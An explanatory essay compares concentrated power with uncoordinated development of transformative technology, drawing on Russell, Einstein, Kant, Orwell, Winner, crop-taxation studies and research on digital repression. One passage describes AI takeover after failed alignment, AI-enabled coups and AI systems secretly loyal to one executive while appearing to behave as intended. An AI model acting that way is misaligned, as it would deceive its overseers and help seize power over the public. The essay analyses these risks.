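# Concentrated power or uncoordinated development: two dangers of transformative technology compared

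## What are the two dangers, and why does reducing one seem to increase the other?

A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such a technology could endanger human freedom in two ways. It could let a small group rule everyone else, or many actors could compete to develop it, with none able to restrain the others, until one caused a disaster that nobody could prevent. Nuclear weapons made both dangers a practical political concern in 1945, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived them. The obvious remedy for either danger tends to increase the other. For example, a body strong enough to stop every reckless developer could also oppress the people it protects.

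### Twenty laboratories and one inspectorate

Suppose that twenty laboratories work on a technology that could kill a large part of humanity if someone misused it or made a bad enough mistake, and that each has a one per cent chance per year of causing the disaster, independently of the rest. The chance that all twenty get through a year safely is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 per cent, which leaves a risk of about 18 per cent over one year and about 87 per cent over ten. These numbers are only an illustration, but in real cases too, nineteen careful laboratories cannot make up for a careless twentieth, and the managers of any one laboratory can remove only a small part of the danger by stopping.

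Governments therefore create an inspectorate. It has to find hidden work, get into any building, and shut down laboratories whose owners refuse to stop and may have a national army defending them. If one laboratory can hold out, the inspectorate has failed, so it needs more force than any likely alliance of laboratories. It will also hold the equipment it confiscates and employ people who know how to use it.

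The inspectorate would also need something to stop it from abusing its power. A second inspectorate could oversee the first, but it would need a check of its own. If the laboratories keep enough strength to resist an abusive inspectorate, they can resist an honest one as well. Splitting the inspectorate's powers between several bodies seems better, but a reckless laboratory could lobby any body that has a veto. The dilemma is more severe when protection has to be more complete. If a single failure would mean catastrophe, the inspectorate must reach everywhere and never lapse. A much weaker inspectorate would be enough if society could survive a few failures, and citizens could then keep some means of resisting it.

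Measures against concentrated power can also increase the dangers of uncoordinated development. Giving everyone the technology prevents any ruler from monopolising it, but leaves more people able to misuse it. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours grants that a sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, and that catastrophic misuse would be less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. But it warns that competition to become that sole actor could make everyone more reckless. It concludes that the net effect of concentration on the other risks is unclear, which seems right unless one specifies how the concentration comes about. Some measures help reduce both dangers, such as audits that check whether anyone has tampered with an AI system's objectives.

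### Where power can gather

Power is the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts from the sociologist Max Weber. Power is concentrated when a small group of people can decide important matters for everyone else without effective checks. The board of a central bank sets interest rates for a whole country, but its power is not concentrated in this sense because a legislature can rewrite its mandate.

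Power can gather in a state whose government uses the technology to watch and coerce its own citizens. It can also gather in a company that becomes so rich, or so necessary to governments, that officials no longer dare to regulate it. Or one country can come to dominate the rest, and even if that country is a democracy, foreigners have no vote in it. By share of world output, power is still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the total and no company as much as one per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

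Power can also shift to a small group inside a state or company, which is a separate case because the country's place in the world may not change. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state depend on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, and that company leaders depend on boards and executives. If AI systems took over these people's work, that check on leaders would weaken.

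These distinctions matter in practice because a defence against one kind of concentration can make another easier. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. The inspectorate poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Three senses of freedom

Whether a well-behaved inspectorate does any harm depends on what freedom is. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defined negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. On this definition, a person's freedom depends on the size of that area, not on who sets its limits. Berlin accepted that a "liberal-minded despot" could therefore leave his subjects a large measure of freedom, and that a democracy might leave them less. He also quoted the saying "Freedom for the pike is death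 for the minnows" to explain why the law must limit some people's freedom to protect others.

Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), argues that non-interference is too weak an ideal. He imagines a person who finds every door open, but with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. The person can go through a door only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit therefore equates freedom with non-domination, or not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. His oldest example is the Roman slave with a kindly master. Another is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has great power over her but never interferes with her choices, an example recounted in Prospect's *Book review* of Pettit's *Just Freedom*.

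Suppose that for thirty years the inspectorate closes dangerous laboratories and leaves everyone else alone, although no court or parliament could make it do so. Ordinary people have lost no freedom as Berlin defines it, but as Pettit defines it they lost their freedom on the day the inspectorate became too powerful to resist, because they now live as they please only while the inspectors remain well disposed. A follower of Berlin could still oppose the inspectorate because it might interfere later, but the two views disagree about an inspectorate that is certain never to interfere. Stead and Hobbs are closer to Berlin on this point, perhaps unintentionally, since they hold that power gained through AI does harm only when someone uses it to disempower others.

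Non-domination also gives some reason to object to the laboratories. A director who could kill a million people at will and answers to nobody already dominates them. An accident fits the idea less well, because Pettit ties domination to control by another agent, and nobody controls an accident. Someone who judges the two dangers only by non-domination will therefore tend to think concentrated power is worse, and will have to count the deaths separately.

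The third sense of freedom is a people's collective ability to change its rulers. Berlin separated the question "Who governs me?" from that of how far government interferes. Pettit joins them, because a state that can protect its citizens from one another probably has enough power to dominate them itself. He proposes popular control. Checks and entrenched rights limit what officials can do, people contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and elections make people aware of their own power and lead them to see officials as their servants. Some critics object that a people strong enough to control its government must be strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit responds that this kind of popular power can gather enough support only for complaints against government. That is plausible for large uprisings but less so for a majority with a grudge, which is one reason he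 wants basic rights that a majority cannot easily remove.

### Development without coordination

Uncoordinated development means that many actors compete to develop a technology, with no shared means of slowing, stopping or setting limits. This is separate from how fast they work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took only a few years and employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. One government directed it, so it was closely coordinated internally, though it had no agreement with the German scientists working on the same problem. The twenty laboratories might take fifty years over their work and still have no way of stopping together when one of them found a reason to. Slow progress gives people time to notice a danger, but they also need some means of acting on what they notice.

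Competition often brings race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to cut back on safety because slower ones lose. The pressure is strongest when the first to finish gains most of the reward. It may be mild when several developers can share a market, but they still have no common way to slow development.

### World government after 1945, and Kant's warning

The modern argument began within days of the first atomic bombings. Three days after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing about the bomb in an article that the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has republished with notes. He expected the American monopoly to be short. He predicted that nations would then fight for uranium as they had fought for oil, and that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would wipe out the large cities and leave scattered farming communities.

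Russell's remedy was an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and armed forces to guard both. He wrote approvingly that such an authority would be "irresistible", but he also thought it Utopian. Failing that, the United States could use its temporary lead to force every country outside its alliance to disarm, by fighting one or two brief wars. He doubted that Washington would do this, and hoped instead that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to keep the peace. With each alternative, he accepted less consent in exchange for order. *Russell's View of Life Without World Government* notes that in domestic politics, by contrast, he preferred to err on the side of anarchy rather than tyranny.

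By 1947 Russell had refined his case. In a lecture reported by The Spectator (1947), he said that inspection might prevent the manufacture of atomic weapons in peacetime, but that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent it in war. How far he would have gone to establish such a government is disputed. Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war with the Soviet Union outright from calling for it only under certain conditions, and counts Russell's demand for world government or international control of atomic energy among those conditions.

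Albert Einstein reached a similar conclusion with more open misgivings. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported his proposal that the United States commit the secret of the bomb to a world government. In a newspaper text from October 1945, preserved by the archive Papers Past, he wrote that "of course" he feared the tyranny of such a government, but that he feared another war more. He added that if states did not create it by agreement, the victor of a future war would impose it in a far more dangerous form. According to Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)* (2017), he later asked, as a safeguard, that the people of each country elect its representatives by secret ballot, so that the representatives would speak for people rather than governments. Voters could then change their rulers, but only if a government with a monopoly on force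 kept holding elections.

Immanuel Kant had considered a world state a century and a half earlier and backed away from the idea. He agreed that constant war would push states towards a common authority. But Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* quotes his warnings that such an authority might bring "the most fearful despotism", and that laws lose their vigour as the range of government grows. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant preferred peace through a balance of vigorously competing powers to peace secured by despotism "on the graveyard of freedom". By despotism he meant a government that carries out laws of its own making and treats the public will as its private will. An inspectorate that wrote and enforced its own rules would fit that definition, even if its staff were kind.

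Fang finds two mechanisms behind Kant's warning against a world state. First, the ruler of an ordinary state has to leave people some freedom for trade and industry, because a poor state is weak against its rivals, and that freedom allows an informed public to develop. A world ruler has no rivals and so lacks this reason to allow freedom. Second, the business of a world state is too remote from daily life for most people to keep watching it. Pauline Kleingeld and Arthur Ripstein instead read Kant as objecting only to a world state that came about by force. Fang replies that Kant thought most states began in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now.

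If Kleingeld is right, Kant's warning applies to only part of the 1945 programme: Russell's American-imposed peace, but not Einstein's government by agreement. If Fang is right, it applies to both. Modern communications have probably weakened the point about remoteness, but the point about missing rivals does not depend on the era. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, most liberal theorists favour authoritative international institutions over a world state.

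Russell wrote in 1945 that either war or civilisation must end. Eighty years later, states have kept their bombs and their sovereignty without a nuclear war, so his alternatives look too stark. But we cannot know from a single run of history how much of this was luck. George Orwell, writing in the same year as Russell, instead expected the bomb to strengthen a few great states.

### Singletons, lock-in and machines that rule

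In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised what Russell wanted and Kant feared. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field), and even a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another. A singleton therefore need not concentrate power in a few people's hands. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technologies would devastate civilisation unless governance became far stronger, makes that ability look more necessary.

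The drawback is that no independent states would exist outside a bad singleton. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. Bostrom observes that none of this would work against a bad singleton, which is close to the point Fang draws from Kant. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last for ever. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could cause lock-in because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, and because AI systems could preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

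AI systems could also seize control against human wishes, leaving no person in power. Such an AI takeover could happen if alignment fails. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what the people responsible for it intend. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately, requires systems that do what the plotters intend. Better alignment therefore makes a takeover less likely without making a coup less likely. It may even help the plotters, because people who distrust their AI systems have a reason not to attempt a power grab with them, as 80,000 Hours notes.

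Uncoordinated development and concentrated power can each lead to an AI takeover or a coup. A laboratory in a race may skip the tests that would have revealed a misaligned system, but a sole developer under no pressure can also get alignment wrong, and then no rival system exists to oppose the result. A race can also help people plotting a coup if it leads an army to deploy AI systems before anyone has checked whose orders they follow. Takeovers and coups can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because an AI system secretly loyal to one executive would appear to behave as intended while serving another end, and so might a system with aims that nobody gave it.

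## Did earlier technologies concentrate power or distribute it?

The best-known answer to this question is about weapons. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), published ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained that newspapers were printing diagrams of protons and neutrons but hardly asking how difficult the bomb was to make. This mattered, he argued, because despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon of an age is expensive or hard to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones.

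### Orwell's rule and its exceptions

Orwell thought that whether a weapon concentrates or distributes power depends on who can get hold of it. Gunsmiths could make a flintlock musket almost anywhere, and he believed this made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Abyssinians and Moroccans could fight for their independence. After the rifle, he thought, every military advance favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over poor ones. He counted five states able to fight a major war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to complete this concentration of power, because its few owners would tacitly agree not to use it on each other and would threaten only people who could not retaliate.

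Orwell wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have "plunged us back into barbarism". A weapon can therefore be democratic in his sense and still make uncoordinated development more dangerous.

Orwell's forecast was partly right. Few states have nuclear weapons, and the great powers that have them have avoided full-scale war with one another. But he also expected the bomb to make the position of subject peoples more hopeless, and within thirty years most of the European colonies were independent. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, to opponents with far cheaper weapons. Dozens of countries became democracies while the most powerful weapon was one of the most expensive ever built. A defender of Orwell's rule could reply that the Kalashnikov rifle was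 the dominant weapon in these wars, since no government dared to use a nuclear bomb against guerrillas. But we can't use the rule to predict anything if we decide which weapon was dominant only after seeing who won.

Earlier cases are mixed too. Warhorses, armour and castles were expensive, but in much of medieval Europe they left power with many local lords whom kings could not easily control. This was bad for peasants, but it did not put one despot in charge. Siege cannon cost even more and tended to favour kings, because few lords could afford them. The effect of a weapon therefore depends on how many people can pay for it, not just on its price. The breech-loading rifle was cheap, but it also armed the European soldiers who conquered most of Africa between about 1880 and 1914. The Boers and Moroccans had such rifles, yet the Boers lost their war and Morocco lost its independence in 1912.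 A cheap weapon was often not enough against an army with better supplies and organisation.

Orwell conceded that his rule had exceptions and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". But he chose his own examples, and wars have many causes besides weapons. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can treat technology as the cause of events without noticing, although their attention to tactics, strategy and leadership sometimes prevents this.

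### Can a machine favour one kind of politics?

*Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, by the historian Lewis Mumford (1964), applies a similar distinction beyond weapons, to whole ways of organising work. Mumford used "democratic technics" for small-scale production that a craftsman or farmer directs, mostly with human skill and animal energy. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies. Mumford called these organisations human machines because their members did standard tasks and were replaceable. They produced enough food to support large cities, but they relied on forced labour.

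Ancient rulers never fully controlled these human machines. Villages resisted them, so even the Roman Empire left conquered places considerable autonomy once it had collected its taxes. About 90 per cent of workers farmed, which mostly confined mass organisation to the towns. If orders stopped arriving, the system could collapse. The people in it could also disobey, a weakness that Mumford thought automation had removed. He believed that modern citizens accepted the system because it gave them a share of its goods, an arrangement he called a "magnificent bribe".

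Mumford's theory is hard to test because he relied on a broad reading of history and did not compare societies systematically. He also acknowledged that craftsmen kept some control over their work even under the most oppressive kings, so small-scale production alone does not make a society politically free. His point about disobedience is more useful because it concerns what rulers need from their subjects.

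In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner tried to explain more exactly how a technology could favour one political arrangement over another. Sometimes people use a design to win a dispute. In the 1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his Chicago factory while fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had destroyed the union. Winner's most famous example is less secure. He repeated a biographer's account that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island so that buses, and therefore poor and black New Yorkers, could not reach the beach. The political scientist Allan Dafoe treats this story only as an allegation in the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology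 is unstoppable*.

A technology can also shift power without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. Winner reports that the number of California tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanisation, but Winner found nobody who thought the inventors had intended these effects.

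His more controversial claim is that some technologies are inherently political. He distinguished technologies that require a certain political arrangement from those that are only strongly compatible with it, and asked whether the arrangement applies only to the people operating the technology or also to the rest of society. He thought the atomic bomb required a strict chain of command under any form of government, and that democracies had to keep its habits from spreading to the rest of society. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim that small, local energy systems suited democracy but did not guarantee it.

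People can easily mistake a convenient arrangement for a necessary one. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that workers in cotton mills and on railways would still have to obey orders after a socialist revolution. The business historian Alfred Chandler later found that American railways needed large managerial hierarchies because the older family firm could not run them. Winner mentions car-assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible counterexamples, but does not settle the question. He worries that once people accept a claim of practical necessity, they stop considering other moral reasons, such as a worker's right to a say in running the factory.

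In the 1970s the environmentalist Denis Hayes suggested that a society might need to be totalitarian to rely on nuclear power safely. Russell Ayres, who studied the legal effects of using plutonium as reactor fuel, expected fear of theft to create pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. France has remained a democracy while drawing most of its electricity from reactors for about four decades and recycling plutonium as fuel. Nuclear power therefore does not require a totalitarian government, though it may still give governments a reason to watch people more closely, much as the inspectorate would have.

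Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers of technology have focused too much on single artefacts and their immediate social effects. Studying one bridge or harvester, for example, will not explain why whole societies adopt technologies that leave many of their members worse off.

### Competition between societies

Dafoe argues that technology gives societies new options and that military and economic competition pushes them to take those options. A society that adopts a powerful technology tends to grow richer or stronger than its neighbours, who must then copy it or risk defeat. Japan's rulers had deliberately limited technological development for centuries when Commodore Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853 and forced them to open the country to trade. Within fifteen years, the Meiji Restoration had begun a desperate effort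 to catch up.

On this view, a technology can spread even if most people would be better off without it. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* gives the example of farming, which probably lowered the health and welfare of the median person for a long time. Farming societies still spread across most of the world, because competition selects for societies that can win, whether or not their people are happier or freer.

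Many sociologists and historians of technology disagree. They argue that "technology" is too vague an abstraction to drive history, and that every invention involved people with rival ideas about what to build. For instance, nobody could have known in advance what shape the bicycle would take. They have shown that inventors and users often had real choices, but this does not refute Dafoe's argument about competition. A society has more freedom to choose when its rivals are weak or far away, as Japan's were before 1853, so both sides may be right about different circumstances.

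Competition between states does not always favour despots, however. Rulers who need willing soldiers and educated workers to defeat their rivals may have to offer those people something in return. Kant thought a similar pressure led rulers to tolerate trade. But the same competition may spread harsher rule when states need only grain and obedience from their people.

### Grain, water and the origin of the state

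Farming was the first technology to transform society on this scale, and it usually left people under more rulers. The standard explanation is that better farming produced a surplus, which could feed officials and soldiers. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue instead that states arose where farmers grew food that was easy to take. Cereals ripen together, and farmers must store them for the rest of the year, so a tax collector can seize part of the store and carry it to a distant ruler. Cassava, a root crop, can stay in the ground until someone needs it and rots soon after harvest, so a ruler cannot easily tax it even when a village has plenty.

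The three economists tested this on 1,248 societies described by ethnographers, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They ranked political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked about 0.7 of a level higher than the others. But hierarchy could have caused cereal growing, since rulers may have made people plant cereals. The economists therefore used only the part of crop choice they could predict from climate, based on how many calories cereals could yield in each place compared with roots and tubers. On this estimate, growing cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, about the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Land productivity had no significant effect once they took cereals into account.

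Climate could still be related to something else that encourages states, such as less disease. Mayshar and colleagues therefore looked at the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492, which changed what farmers could grow in almost every region. In data covering the territory of 159 modern countries at fifty-year intervals, hierarchy increased where cereals gained an advantage over roots and tubers, but not where land only became more productive. They also compared about 4,100 archaeological sites from before and after the start of farming, and found that signs of complex hierarchy became more common only where farming had probably begun with cereals.

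This is good evidence that the type of crop mattered, but weaker evidence that taxation was the reason. The data on tax burdens cover only 56 societies, and the link between tax burdens and cereals is not statistically significant once the economists account for differences between continents. They accept that other explanations are possible. For example, shared grain stores might have needed leaders to manage them, or cereals might have encouraged trade and a demand for law and order. Their scale also measures levels of authority, not how rulers treated people, so a mild state and a cruel one could rank equally.

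They do, however, compare anarchy with a selfish ruler in a theoretical model. Under anarchy, bandits multiply until stealing grain yields no more than foraging. A ruler who wants only revenue drives the bandits away and sets a tax rate low enough that farmers keep growing cereals, which leaves the farmers better off than under anarchy. But the model assumes that the ruler keeps the promised rate, which opponents of concentrated power doubt. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states from forming and held back economic development, though people whose food was safe from taxation may have disagreed.

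Control of water could also concentrate power. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), by Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender, found that modern countries where geography and climate had made farming depend on irrigation were about six points less democratic on a 21-point scale than countries where rain was enough. Regions within countries showed a similar pattern. The historian Karl Wittfogel had earlier argued that irrigation produced despotism because it needed a large bureaucracy to run the canals. Bentzen and her colleagues instead think that landowners in dry areas could monopolise the water and the fertile land, and later used their wealth to resist democracy. But irrigation does not always concentrate power. Farmers near Valencia in Spain have for centuries elected officials to share out canal water, as Elinor Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

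*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (Turchin et al., 2022) used a large historical database to test 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex societies. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. This supports Dafoe's view that competition favours societies with stronger armies. The result fits less well with the finding that land productivity did not matter, although Turchin's team was explaining how societies grew over time and not only how many levels of authority they had. Large societies are not always despotic, so none of these results confirms Orwell's rule.

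### Soldiers and workers

In the nineteenth century, technology seems to have made rulers more dependent on ordinary people. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways allowed governments to move and supply far larger armies. They found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the share of people under arms, which counts against the idea that it created the mass army by giving citizens a reason to fight. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made mass armies less useful.

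Some scholars argue that this need for soldiers gave ordinary people bargaining power. A government that wants millions of men to risk their lives may have to offer them votes, pensions or heavier taxes on the rich. Britain fits the argument fairly well, because Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women, in 1918. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union do not fit it, because both raised enormous armies while denying their people any say in government. Soldiers who expect to be shot for refusing to fight have little to bargain with, so people seem to gain power from a ruler's need for them only if they can refuse together and survive.

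The need for mass armies has also faded in most rich democracies, but their citizens have kept the vote. Rights may therefore outlast the conditions that helped people win them, at least for a few decades.

Factory workers also gained bargaining power, but slowly. *Power and Progress* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) argues that new technology raises wages only if employers still need more workers and those workers are strong enough to claim a share of the gains. For decades after Britain's first textile factories opened, output grew while real wages barely rose and people worked longer hours. Wages rose faster from the mid-nineteenth century, when railways and newer industries created more skilled jobs and workers began to win the right to organise and vote. Economic historians dispute how long wages stagnated. Demand for labour, trade unions and the electorate all grew over roughly the same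 period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise in wages.

Acemoglu and Johnson also show that the same technology can have opposite effects on different people. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, made cotton much more profitable in the American South, and planters responded by expanding slavery. Workers in the Lancashire mills that spun this cotton eventually formed unions and gained the vote. The difference depended on the law and on who could use force, and the machinery determined neither.

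People sometimes choose a technology because it will give them power over others. McCormick chose moulding machines, a worse technology, because they weakened his workers, so the struggle for power came before the technology. Napoleon III had broad boulevards built through Paris partly to make street fighting harder, after crowds had fought effectively in the narrow streets during the revolution of 1848. A historian who looked only at the results might conclude that the machines and boulevards had concentrated power by themselves.

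### What seems to make the difference

A technology's fixed cost, which is what someone must spend before getting any use from it, affects how many people can control it. The price of a tomato harvester drove most growers out of business. But a high cost does not always produce despotism, because the owner may be a government that voters can dismiss. In medieval Europe, expensive weapons did not strengthen only the king, because enough lords could also afford them.

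Rulers also gain when a technology produces something they can easily tax or seize. The studies of cereals are the strongest evidence for this, because the economists could use climate and the movement of crops to separate cause from effect. Rulers can gain in the same way by controlling something everyone needs, such as irrigation water, even if the harvest is hard to seize.

Ease of observation probably matters too. A collector has to know what a farmer has before taking it, and a grain store is easier to find than a root still in the ground. But none of these historical studies measures observation separately from taxation, and modern surveillance provides better evidence of its effects.

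The number of people whose cooperation rulers need may explain some of what Orwell attributed to cost. Muskets were cheap, but they were also useful only when many soldiers carried them, whereas a few people can operate an atomic bomb. The two world wars separate these factors, because ships, tanks and artillery were extremely expensive and governments still needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. Orwell's rule would predict despotism in every country that fought with these weapons, but Britain became more democratic during the first war and remained a democracy through the second. Germany and the Soviet Union needed at least as many people, but their governments had destroyed the independent unions and parties through which those people could have refused to cooperate.

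## What has digital technology done to political freedom so far?

In the twentieth century, workers and soldiers usually needed unions, parties and printing presses to refuse a ruler's demands together, and a government could close these. Mobile phones and the internet have made it much easier for people to organise and for governments to watch them do it. Orwell would probably have called the phone a democratic tool because ordinary people can afford one, but the networks it depends on belong to a few companies that a government can pressure.

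In *Liberation Technology* (2010), the political scientist Larry Diamond argued that the internet and mobile phones were helping citizens to voice opinions, organise protests and widen their freedom. The best-known reply, Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion*, appeared in January 2011, the month protesters drove out Tunisia's president. Morozov argued that rulers would use the same tools for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. Secret police who once had to interrogate people to find out who an activist's friends were could now look at Facebook. He also expected online entertainment to distract many people from politics.

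The two men disagreed less than the titles of their works suggest. Diamond had already warned that autocratic governments were learning to master the new technology, and he thought political organisation and strategy would help decide who prevailed. They left open how large each effect would be and where it would appear. Economists and political scientists have since measured both.

### Mobile internet and approval of governments

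Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, followed the spread of 3G networks, which made it practical to browse the web on a phone. They combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared how opinion changed in regions that gained coverage with how it changed over the same years in regions that did not. Simply comparing the opinions of people with and without fast mobile internet would not have shown its effect, because people who have it tend to be richer, younger and more urban.

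Phone companies might still have expanded first into places where opinion was already shifting. Guriev and colleagues therefore also used data on lightning strikes. Lightning damages equipment and makes it costlier to maintain, so 3G tended to spread more slowly in regions with more lightning. If approval of the government also changed less in those regions, the slower spread of 3G is a likely reason, unless lightning is related to political opinion in some other way.

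On average, approval of governments fell as 3G coverage grew. This happened only where governments did not censor the internet, and approval fell further where those governments censored newspapers and television. In the few least corrupt countries, Guriev and colleagues found that approval rose with coverage. People with 3G also responded more strongly to real scandals, such as those exposed by the Panama Papers, a huge 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies. Many people therefore seem to have learned something true about their rulers from the internet, as optimists had hoped, but censorship seems to have been enough to prevent this, as Morozov had feared.

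Lower approval of a government does not necessarily make a country freer. As mobile internet spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and anti-establishment populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Some populists have weakened courts and independent media after winning power, as Viktor Orbán's government did in Hungary after 2010. The internet can therefore help voters remove one government but leave them with another that is harder to control.

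### A student network and the Russian protests of 2011

Discontent by itself rarely threatens a ruler, because few people will protest if they expect to be alone. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied whether VK, Russia's most popular social network, helped people overcome this problem after fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election set off protests in many cities. Cities with many VK users might have protested more for other reasons, such as having more students.

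The economists got around this difficulty by using an accident in VK's history. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited other students through a university forum and approved each account himself. These first users attracted friends and relatives in their home towns, so VK spread earlier there and still had more users five years later. The economists could therefore compare cities by how many of their students attended the university in Durov's time, controlling for how many attended a few years earlier or later. It is hard to see how this timing could have affected protests in 2011 except through VK.

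They estimated that 10 per cent more VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent. They also checked protests in the same cities before VK existed, including those in the last years of the Soviet Union. VK use in 2011 did not predict these earlier protests, so the result is probably not due to some cities having always been more rebellious.

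The estimates later turned out to be more fragile than they looked. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities, which distorted two control variables, the distances from each city to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the home towns of Durov's fellow students no longer predicted VK use reliably, and the method cannot work without that link. The economists' explanation is that the two distances are so closely related that a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. When they used driving distances instead, the link returned and the results were close to the original ones, at about 4.3 points and 18 per cent. But the effect on the chance of a protest could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

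Results deserve a little caution when researchers choose new controls after the old ones fail. But even with the original controls corrected, cities that had sent more students in Durov's time were more likely to have protests, while the older and younger groups of students made no clear difference. This is fairly good evidence that Durov's fellow students are connected with the protests. The evidence that VK is the connection depends more on which distances one uses.

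VK seems more likely to have increased protest by helping people who were already angry agree on a time and place, and see that their friends were going, than by turning people against the government. Support for the ruling party was, if anything, higher where VK had more users, although the corrected estimates of this are imprecise. VK also had more effect on protest in larger cities, and large cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had less protest than those where most people used the same network. People discussed the fraud on both networks, so the split should not have mattered much if VK increased protest mainly by spreading information.

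The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism online but deleted posts that might bring a crowd together, even when those posts supported the government.

The Russian protests did not change who ruled the country. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election of March 2012, and penalties for unauthorised protest soon became much heavier. Durov lost control of VK in 2014 after refusing, by his own account, to give the security services data about protesters in Ukraine. Businessmen on good terms with the Kremlin then owned the network, which had helped people organise.

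### What happens when dictators censor and watch

Dictators now have more reason to fear protests, relative to coups, than they once did. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, report that protests brought down 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, compared with 16 per cent between 1946 and 2000. The share that fell to coups dropped from about a third to 9 per cent.

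To measure the response, Frantz and her colleagues used experts' ratings of how much each government censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and promoted state-controlled social networks. They then examined whether a dictatorship that increased its digital repression had less protest the following year than it had at other times. Comparing each country only with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as those between North Korea and Kenya. Measuring protest a year later helps to avoid mistaking the effects of protest for its causes. Experts rated Tunisia as much less repressive in 2011, for example, because protesters had overthrown its government.

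Dictatorships that increased digital repression had a lower risk of protest. They also used more torture and imprisonment, so the new methods supplemented the old ones. This makes sense if the police use monitoring to decide whom to arrest. Regimes that used more digital repression also tended to last longer, but Frantz and colleagues found that this link was small and not statistically significant.

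These comparisons are weaker than those that use lightning or students' home towns, because governments choose when to repress. Censorship would look less effective than it is if rulers tighten it when they expect trouble, and more effective than it is if rulers who are gaining strength in other ways also censor more.

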